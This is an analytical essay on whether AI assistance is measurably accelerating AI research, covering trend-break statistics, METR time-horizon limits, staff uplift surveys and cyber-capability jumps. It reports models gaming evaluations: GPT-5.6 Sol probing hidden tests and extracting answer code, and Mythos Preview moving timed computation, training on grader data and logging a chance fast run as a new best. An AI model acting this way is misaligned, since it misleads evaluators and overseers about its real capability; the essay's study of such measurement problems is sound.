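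The Mythos Preview card also includes a small example of how searching for a best result can produce a false record. While trying to make a program faster, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly on identical code. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the typical time was still about 7.58. The program had not improved, but with enough repetitions one run was bound to be unusually fast by chance.

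The simplest standard correction for running several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With three breakpoints, the threshold for each test would fall from 5% to 1.7%. An even chance of detecting a doubling would then take 5.7 months instead of 4.7, and an 80% chance would take 7.7 months instead of 6.7. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. For a search over many dates, economists often use the sup-F (Quandt–Andrews) test, which compares the strongest bend found at any date with the strongest bend that such a search would typically find in data with no real bend.

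The published tables for the sup-F test assume long series, so with only nine models a simulation is safer. The analyst generates thousands of straight trends with the real release dates and realistic noise, runs the entire search on each, and counts how often it finds a bend at least as large as the one in the actual data. Repeating the test at every release creates the same problem that medical researchers have when they check a trial's results before it ends. They use sequential methods that spread the 5% false-positive rate over all the planned tests.

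Anthropic's walk-forward analysis addresses this problem by testing whether earlier models also looked like trend breaks when they were new. But a ranking of only nine models is weak evidence. Even if the trend had not changed, Mythos Preview would have had a one-in-nine chance of being the most unusual.

The best protection is new data. After Mythos Preview's result suggested a bend, an analyst could fix the breakpoint and test only later models. Because those models did not influence the choice of breakpoint, the 5% error rate would apply again. Waiting for them would delay detection further.

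### The ceiling on METR's measurements

METR has a shortage of long tasks. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the longest takes a person 30 hours, and very few take more than 16. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, only five have been timed with people, and the times for the rest are estimates. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

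The shortage already existed in 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range of the best models' horizons that year. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

When a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, its 50% horizon depends increasingly on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

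METR corrected a related mistake on 3 March. Its program had penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow. A shallower curve reaches 50% at too long a task for a strong model, which succeeds on most tasks, and at too short a task for a weak model, which fails most of them. The mistake therefore made the trend look slightly steeper than it was. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

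Errors in the task times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to include some whose length METR has overestimated, just as the highest score in an exam is probably partly due to luck. This raises the estimated horizons of the strongest models. To estimate by how much, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. METR considers the result very uncertain.

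| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the March correction | about 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in task times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

METR found that reasonable alternatives generally stayed within its intervals. At the 89-day doubling time it measured for models since 2024, the difference between the first and last rows is three and a half months of progress, which is small compared with a trend that spans years. But most of the alternatives lower the newest models' horizons and leave the older ones almost unchanged. This kind of error bends the end of the series upward, where analysts look for acceleration, and averaging over more models won't remove it. In January,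 one of the original time-horizon study's main authors wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

The ceiling also affects which models enter the series. METR publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate. In mid-August, Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to its tracker, which had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR's general explanation for such gaps is limited capacity. If it also omits models because their horizons are too long to measure, the trend will lack the points that could best show an acceleration.

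### When a model cheats

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested in its standard harness. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests METR used to check its work. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

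The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at 89 days per doubling. Intervals based on resampling would not reflect this uncertainty, because it comes from a decision about what counts as success. Discarding the attempts avoids that decision but leaves METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

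All three treatments have problems. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its capability. If newer models cheat more often, that understatement could hide an acceleration. Counting cheating as success could make capability appear to accelerate when it hasn't. METR adds that the prompts and exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

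METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge one model when direct measurement fails. But if analysts use the trend to judge a model, they can't cite that model as evidence that the trend has not changed.

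Cheating affects Anthropic's tests too. In a test of how much a model could speed up a training program, Mythos Preview moved the relevant computation outside the timed section. In a forecasting test, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such attempts and had people check every top score. These checks work only if the evaluators recognise the trick, and Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before.

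### METR's results since September

METR has since moved towards fewer and more varied tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks for the capability tests, over ten working days (METR, 2026). The tasks included a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to assess. Such tasks may resemble research more closely than the old suite does, but with only five, each one strongly influences the overall impression.

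The choice of analysis can add substantial uncertainty to the statistical error. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was a ratio of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or near 3, a wider range than the formal interval.

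Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, the ratio of 1.9 overstates Anthropic's acceleration.

METR also had access to unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also lengthen the recent part of the series, which is the most effective way to reduce the error in its slope. Outsiders with only public scores must wait for the next releases.

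On 20 November, METR updated its capability measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

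The longer tasks can measure more capable models, but their lengths are also estimates, so the error in task times remains. The open-ended tasks add another source of error because people have to judge the results. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of the designs useful. If every model scores zero on a test, it can't show which model is better or how fast they are improving, just as a saturated test can't when every model scores near the maximum.

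## How to tell whether AI caused an acceleration

Even a perfect measurement of an acceleration would not show what caused it. A company's models can improve faster because it bought more computing power, hired more researchers, had a good idea or gave its researchers better AI tools. Anthropic's threshold concerns only AI-attributable acceleration, the part caused by AI doing or assisting research.

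### One bend, several causes

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs. At 15 index points a year, that would be 10 points from algorithms and 5 from growing training compute. The pace could then double in several ways:

| Change | Points from algorithms | Points from training compute | Total per year |
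|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Training compute grows four times as fast | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| A larger staff improves algorithms 2.5 times as fast | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| The same staff does so with AI assistance | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Both parts double, for a mixture of reasons | 20 | 10 | 30 |

An analyst who sees only the index can't tell the last four rows apart.

The effects of different causes can also multiply. Suppose a new computing cluster and AI assistance would each speed up algorithmic work by 40% on their own. Together they nearly double the speed (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). Part of that gain exists only because both are present, so there is no obviously right way to divide the credit. It is clearer to ask how fast progress would have been without AI, which in this example is 1.4 times the old speed.

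More compute was an obvious possible explanation for Mythos Preview's jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ operations to train it. That would roughly match the field's long-run trend, though it could still have been a large increase for Anthropic. Zvi also credits the model's larger size.

A result from July complicates this explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had scored on the old trend, but Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was the first Opus-class model to score above it. If Opus 5 is about as large as its predecessors, something other than size raised its score. Anthropic may have applied methods it first used on the larger models, but the scores alone can't rule out AI assistance.

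### Anthropic's evidence on Mythos Preview

The Mythos Preview card presents interviews as its most direct evidence. Anthropic asked the people behind the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that they had made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time.

One result from outside testers makes this more plausible. They gave Claude models a machine-learning task with an unpublished solution. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview would have come largely from Opus 4.6 and older models, which were evidently weaker at this kind of work. The task also had quick feedback and easily checked answers, so the older models would probably have contributed even less to messier research.

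Interviews are better at establishing who had an idea than how long it would have taken to produce a result without AI. Suppose a researcher has an idea and an AI model writes the code for the twenty experiments that test it. The researcher can honestly call the advance human, but the result may have arrived two months early, and those two months are acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic doesn't explain how much help counted as significant, or how much of the 5.8-point jump the identified advances account for.

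Anthropic also argues that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, so even if AI caused a bend in it, the cause would be those models and not the one under assessment. Greenblatt objects that if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, one should expect a stronger model to speed it up more. Anthropic's argument does show that the slope can't measure Mythos Preview's own contribution, but it is no reason to think that contribution is small.

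During the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. In some cases, an apparent discovery turned out to be the model reliably carrying out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it became less clear who deserved credit once Anthropic had reconstructed the full timeline. The company acknowledges a selection bias, because it investigated only positive claims. Such follow-ups can correct overestimates but can't find contributions that nobody noticed.

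Outsiders can check very little of this:

| Evidence | What Anthropic published | What a proper check would require |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | The conclusion | The advances, their dates and a record of how people used AI |
| Staff survey | The design and the average | The individual answers and some measured output |
| Progress multiplier | An upper limit of 2 and a rough statement of the uplift needed to reach it | The formula and the data behind it |
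| Early claims | A general description | The individual cases |

Anthropic says the interviews are the evidence it is least able to substantiate publicly, because the details are research secrets, but it gave external reviewers more information about the advances.

### What the staff survey measured

The estimate of Mythos Preview's own effect starts from a March 2026 poll of Anthropic's research staff. They estimated their uplift, which is the ratio of their output with Mythos Preview to their output with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The 130 answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also gives a median of around 4.

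*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the design of an informal Slack poll of staff, which Anthropic set out in the Opus 4.7 system card. Participation was voluntary, and respondents chose from a list of options instead of entering a number. The question included an example with an uplift of 1.25. Anthropic warned that quick reactions to such a question are unlikely to be reliable, partly because many employees now do different work than they did when models were weaker.

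These weaknesses push the average in different directions. Enthusiastic users may have been more likely to respond, which would raise it, but the example of 1.25 would tend to lower it. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat below 4.

Other surveys give lower figures. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work, which isn't quite the same as output. Respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group it studied. METR suspects they had in mind its past findings of a gap between how much people think AI speeds them up and how much it does.

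The value of AI's work can differ a lot from the amount of work it does. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Anthropic offers this as an example of work that would not have happened without AI. Counting it as four years of research output would be misleading, because nobody had thought it worth close to that much time. The survey question excluded such projects, but respondents had to make that adjustment mentally.

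Even accurate answers would not be enough to work out the uplift for the whole company. If half the staff doubled their output and the other half increased it eightfold, the geometric mean would be 4, but total output would be five times as high. If the same few reviewers had to check all of it, the company might gain much less than either group. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

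Greenblatt's main complaint is that Anthropic left "productivity uplift" undefined. He distinguishes four meanings:

- **Serial uplift:** how many times faster everyone would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, to make up for losing AI.
- **Parallel uplift:** how many times more staff of the same quality the company would need instead.
- **Uplift on current work:** how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI.
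- **Share of the work done by AI:** for example, the fraction of code that AI writes, which is hard to convert into any of the other measures.

A fourfold serial uplift is a much larger gain than a fourfold uplift on current work, because people with AI tools choose more of the tasks that AI does well. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the serial uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55.

### From uplift to progress

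Anthropic combined the survey with an estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. This gave a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI assistance raises the overall pace of AI progress, of less than 2. The company added that reaching 2 would require roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about 40. It did not publish the formula, but a power law shows what the claim implies:

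progress multiplier = uplift^b

If the exponent b were 1, progress would rise in step with output. If b were 0, extra output would make no difference. Anthropic's doubling at an uplift of 40 gives

b = ln 2 / ln 40 = 0.693 / 3.689 ≈ 0.19

and an uplift of 4 then gives 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3. On these figures, Mythos Preview was speeding up the company's progress by about 30%.

Greenblatt estimates that a true fourfold serial uplift would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. In a power law, that means

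b = ln 1.75 / ln 4 = 0.560 / 1.386 ≈ 0.40

and a doubling at an uplift of about 5.6. He also reports his understanding of a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a doubling takes an uplift of about 8.

| Basis for the exponent | Exponent | Uplift for a doubling | Progress at uplift 4 | Progress at uplift 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement | 0.19 | 40 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
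| AI Futures Project | 0.33 | 8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Greenblatt's estimate | 0.40 | 5.6 | 1.75 | 2.7 |

The last column uses the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported during METR's investigation in the autumn. METR estimated that the pace rose by a factor of 1.9, which falls between the first two rows. Taken at face value, these two numbers imply an exponent of 0.26, so the pace would double at an uplift of about 15.

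That exponent is only a rough guide. The true exponent is higher if staff overestimated their uplift, and lower if more compute or human ideas caused part of the rise in pace. The 1.9 also comes from comparing recent progress with a period when AI was already helping a little, whereas staff estimated their uplift relative to having no AI.

Greenblatt's full calculation is not a pure power law. He assumes that if researchers worked X times faster and also had X times as much compute for experiments, algorithms would improve X times as fast. He then guesses how to divide the credit:

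pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With four times the labour and the same compute, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Algorithmic improvement accounts for two thirds of progress and the rest continues at the same pace, so overall progress is roughly 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). In this version, the pace doubles at an uplift of 5.3 instead of 5.6.

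He regards labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible too. The choice makes a large difference:

| Labour exponent | Progress at uplift 4 | Uplift for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The first row is outside his range and roughly reproduces Anthropic's claim. In the last row, a true uplift of 4 would already have crossed the threshold.

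Estimating the exponent requires evidence of how well extra labour can replace scarce compute. Greenblatt thinks it can do so reasonably well for increases of up to about thirtyfold. But research may have a hard limit that a power law lacks. If half the time needed to get a result is spent waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast researchers can only double the pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes compute for experiments, human judgement and good data among the possible bottlenecks. A developer could learn about the exponent from its own records, for instance by comparing teams that gained only staff with teams that gained only compute.

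Part of the disagreement may be about what the survey measured. Suppose the true serial uplift is only the square root of the reported one. A reported uplift of 4 would then be a true uplift of 2, and a reported 40 would be a true 6.3, which is close to Greenblatt's doubling point. He accepts that Anthropic's statement would be reasonable if it described a loose survey score, but rejects it as a claim about serial uplift. On his assumptions he is right, because his formula gives progress more than five times as fast at an uplift of 40.

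The two sides differ much less about April itself. Greenblatt guesses that uplift was 1.55, which his formula converts to a multiplier of about 1.2. Anthropic's figures imply a slightly higher multiplier of 1.3, and both are well short of a doubling. The two sides disagree about how much further uplift has to rise to reach a doubling. With an exponent of 0.19, a company could report very large productivity gains for a long time before it had to worry about the threshold.

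### Can a straight trend rule out an AI effect?

When the trend is straight, Anthropic can use the slope ratio as evidence to rule out an AI-driven acceleration. This inference fails if something else slows progress at the same time. Suppose a company gains 10 points a year from algorithms and 5 from growing training compute. Its compute then stops growing just as AI assistance makes algorithmic work 50% faster. The company still gains 15 points a year (10 × 1.5 + 0), so the line stays straight, although the pace would have fallen to 10 without AI. If the remaining problems were also harder, so that the company would have gained only 7.5 points without AI, AI would have to double the pace to keep the line straight, and the slope ratio would still be exactly 1.

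Problems tend to get harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors required ever more research effort. A straight trend in AI may therefore depend on some input growing fast enough to compensate. AI assistance could replace staff growth as that input without changing the trend in the index. Training compute could also become scarce, since Cunningham and colleagues expect that power and capital may limit its growth.

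An index may also average over the wrong skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI training code, from broad ones that matter across the economy. Progress in the narrow ones could speed up AI research while a broad index hardly moved. Anthropic considers this unlikely by default. Because so much talent and compute already goes into AI research, it expects that a dramatic acceleration would require either a model that could replace many senior researchers or specialised skills so extreme that staff would notice them.

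The best reply to the offset problem is that the threshold concerns how fast capabilities arrive, and a straight trend line shows that they are not arriving any faster. By the policy's baseline, a company still gaining 15 points a year has not made two years of progress in one, whatever share of that progress comes from AI. The offset is also unlikely to last, because a slowdown just large enough to cancel a 50% gain would not cancel a fivefold one. If the feedback loop kept strengthening, the trend line would eventually steepen.

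This reply works for the threshold as written, provided that the trend really is straight and the scores aren't just too noisy to show a bend. It works less well for early warning. If compute growth resumed in the first example, the pace would jump from 15 to 20 points a year without any new contribution from AI, and the earlier straight line would have given no sign of the coming jump. Anthropic could solve much of this problem by publishing the growth of its compute and research staff beside the index. If both had grown as before while the line stayed straight, harder problems would be the main thing that could still hide an AI effect.

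### Measuring AI's part in the work

Developers can also measure AI's role in research directly. This gives better evidence about the cause, but most of the measures are in units of work, so they still need a conversion like the one above.

Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

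Research judgement is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and had its models propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But the researcher had chosen poorly in all of these cases, and in 127 others where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

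In July, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5 card that its internal measures showed a meaningful acceleration of its work, but no sustained doubling of the pace that could be attributed to AI. The gains were mostly in carrying out engineering work, with less effect on research judgement. The measures combine productivity estimates with data on how staff use AI and what they produce. Anthropic publishes few of these measures, citing competition, so outsiders have to take its conclusion on trust.

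In September, Anthropic announced an R&D Automation Index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This looks like strong evidence that the company's way of working has changed, but it is hard to infer from it how much the pace of development has changed.

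Suppose Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest. The staff would finish their work 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast, and progress would speed up by only 6% with an exponent of 0.19, or 13% with 0.40. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with work it doesn't lead. It could be smaller if part of the 26% is work that people wouldn't otherwise have done.

The growth of the index may also exaggerate the change. If many tasks fell just short of counting as led by Claude in February, a modest improvement could have pushed many of them past the threshold. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a Claude model might rate another Claude model too highly. A constant bias would affect February and August alike, but replacing the rating model partway through could create a trend by itself. People could check for this by rating a random sample of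 the same tasks without seeing the model's scores.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September, reports a milestone instead of a share. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. This claim about skill shows that AI could be speeding up OpenAI's research, but not by how much.

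Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if a company added no more staff or compute. They express each link in the loop as an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

d + r × c > 1

Here d is the direct effect of past algorithmic gains on the rate of new ones, c is their effect on model capability, and r is the effect of capability on the rate of new gains. In an invented example where d is 0.3, c is 0.5 and r is 0.8, the sum d + rc is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, so growth slows if staff and compute stay fixed. If models became twice as useful for research, r would be 1.6 and the sum would be 1.1, so growth would speed up.

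In a rough calibration on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Cunningham and colleagues find that the condition for a self-sustaining loop holds if each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since coding agents appeared. Over 15 points, productivity would grow by a factor of 3.6 at 9% per point and 8.1 at 15%. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appeared to be strengthening.

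The 9% is based on reported uplift, so it has the same weaknesses as the surveys. A higher reported figure would not necessarily change the answer. The twelvefold uplift from the autumn, spread over the roughly 23 points that the field gained after February 2025, comes to about 11% per point. That is still below 15%, although the recent value could be much higher than this twenty-month average.

This condition is close to the last part of Anthropic's threshold, which requires that the trend be likely to bring even greater acceleration. Whether the condition is met is a separate question from whether AI has already doubled the pace. AI assistance could double the pace once and then reach a bottleneck, or it could start a self-sustaining loop while its contribution was still small.

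Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish three kinds of data: how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among staff, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders could use the first two to repeat the breakdown at the start of this section with real numbers. For the third, someone would still have to judge who deserves credit for each advance.

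An experiment would avoid that judgement. A company could randomly assign its best model to some research teams and an older one to others, then compare how much each group's work improved the next model. The teams with the older model would lose time, and any results they borrowed from the other teams would make the difference look smaller than it was.

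## Why past trends can miss a sudden jump

Anthropic described the main limit of its slope ratio in the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview: "The measurement looks backward; the threshold looks forward." Researchers built Mythos Preview with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and older models, so the slope up to Mythos Preview can only reflect what those older models contributed. Mythos Preview's own effect on research appears later, in the scores of models built with it.

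Anthropic used this argument in its own favour when it assessed the April bend. The argument applies equally to a straight trend, which the company would treat as rule-out evidence. A developer can take some reassurance from a straight trend about the models that helped with the past year's work, but the trend is no evidence about a model that finished training last week.

### How long a new model's effect stays out of the data

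The table shows how long Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview when the company published the model's card and when later Mythos models followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff start using an early Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | System card for Mythos Preview | 6 |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | 15 |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 27 |
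| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | 37 |

When Anthropic made its April assessment, Mythos Preview had no successor to measure. Mythos 5 came out 15 weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began, but a developer settles a model's size, data and design well before its release. Mythos Preview may therefore have helped with only the last stages of Mythos 5, but with much more of Mythos 5.1.

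Noise in the scores adds to this delay. Suppose the first model built entirely with Mythos Preview's help came out at the end of August 2026, and the pace doubled from then on. An analyst would need nearly five more months of releases to have a 50% chance of noticing the change. That would be late January 2027, eleven months after staff first had the tool, and they would have been using stronger tools for most of that time. The August date is an assumption, since Anthropic doesn't publish its development times.

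A developer could make up for the delay by extending the trend line, if progress continues as before. This extrapolation can go wrong in at least four ways. The developer may find a new training method, or train a model on a much larger scale than usual. A jump in one skill may disappear in an average over many skills. Or a skill may improve steadily until it crosses a practical threshold and its consequences suddenly change.

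### New methods and larger training runs

Reasoning models are the best example of a new method. They started almost 5 points above the older trend on Epoch AI's index and then improved faster. Nothing in the scores before September 2024 pointed to either change.

*AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports a similar surprise in a forecasting contest about MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The median forecast for the best score in mid-2022 was 12.7%, but the actual figure was 50.3%. Google reached that score with Minerva, a language model it had trained further on mathematical and scientific text. Minerva attempted each problem many times and gave the most common answer. Neither technique was unusual, but a curve fitted to earlier scores could not account for their effect.

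A jump caused by a large increase in training compute is easier to foresee, at least for the company that makes the increase. Suppose capability rises by 10 index points each time training compute grows tenfold. If a developer usually triples its compute between models, each model gains about 5 points. If it increases compute thirtyfold for one model, that model gains about 15 points. The larger gain breaks the trend over time, even though it fits the relationship between capability and compute exactly.

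OpenAI demonstrated this kind of forecast in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth.

Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't know the compute. Redwood Research, for example, has only guessed that Mythos Preview was a large step in scale for Anthropic. Anthropic itself had some warning, because early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. It therefore arranged a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, which it had never done before.

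A model's performance also depends on how much compute it uses while working. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated cyberattacks. Performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time compute increased by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. Someone who uses ten times as much compute on an attempt can therefore get a better result from a model that evaluators have already tested and plotted.

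### The cyber trend that Mythos Preview broke

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has documented a trend that failed within weeks of its latest revision. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months. That length had risen from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI described eight months as an upper bound and warned that the report was not a forecast.

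AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the institute had cut the estimate from eight months to 4.7. Both figures are for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Part of the revision probably comes from the starting date, because the older data go back to early 2023 and the new figure covers only the period since reasoning models appeared.

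A leave-one-out check can show that no single past model determines a trend's slope, but it can't rule out a future model that departs from the trend. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The later models Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both far above the trend line.

AISI's cyber results show how large the miss can be. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If that length had doubled every eight months, it would have reached about 27 minutes by early April 2026, or about 40 minutes if it had doubled every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

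These results can't show how far above the trend the two models were. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, AISI has timed few people on the long tasks, and if a model never fails, its results don't show where it would start to fail. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI also wrote that it did not know whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

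The jump was much less visible in general software work. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% time horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. One explanation is that Mythos Preview improved more at cyberattacks than at software in general. Another is that METR's tasks were near the limit of what they could measure, which could have hidden a jump of the same size.

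### What the attack simulations added

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into by completing a long chain of steps. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In AISI's April evaluation, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

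A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, and the system card cites a failure on a range of this kind as evidence that the model's improvement was limited. Weeks later, a newer checkpoint (a later version from the same model's training) given to AISI finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

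The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself, because a difference at least that large would occur more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing because no model had finished it before. AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new release. A trend with one point per model cannot show such a jump, and an evaluator who tests only an early checkpoint may give the model a score that is already out of date.

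### An average can hide one skill

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) addresses the same question with an index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, using a modified version of the method behind Epoch AI's general index. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5 months).

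On the general public index, by contrast, outsiders had estimated that Mythos Preview was on trend. Both results can be right. Suppose cyber tests make up a tenth of an index and a model's cyber skill jumps by 15 points, about a year of progress. If the index works roughly like an average, the overall score rises by only 1.5 points. Anthropic gave an error of ±4 points for Mythos 5, so someone watching only the overall score could not distinguish that jump from noise.

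Even within cybersecurity, an average can be misleading. Epoch AI separates finding a weakness in software from developing an exploit, which is code that uses a weakness to do something unauthorised. Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in the second skill. In Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a later, formal version of the test, it could use just one of the bugs, unreliably, while Mythos Preview used four. Yet on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known weaknesses, the score rose only from 0.67 to 0.83, partly because the test was nearly saturated.

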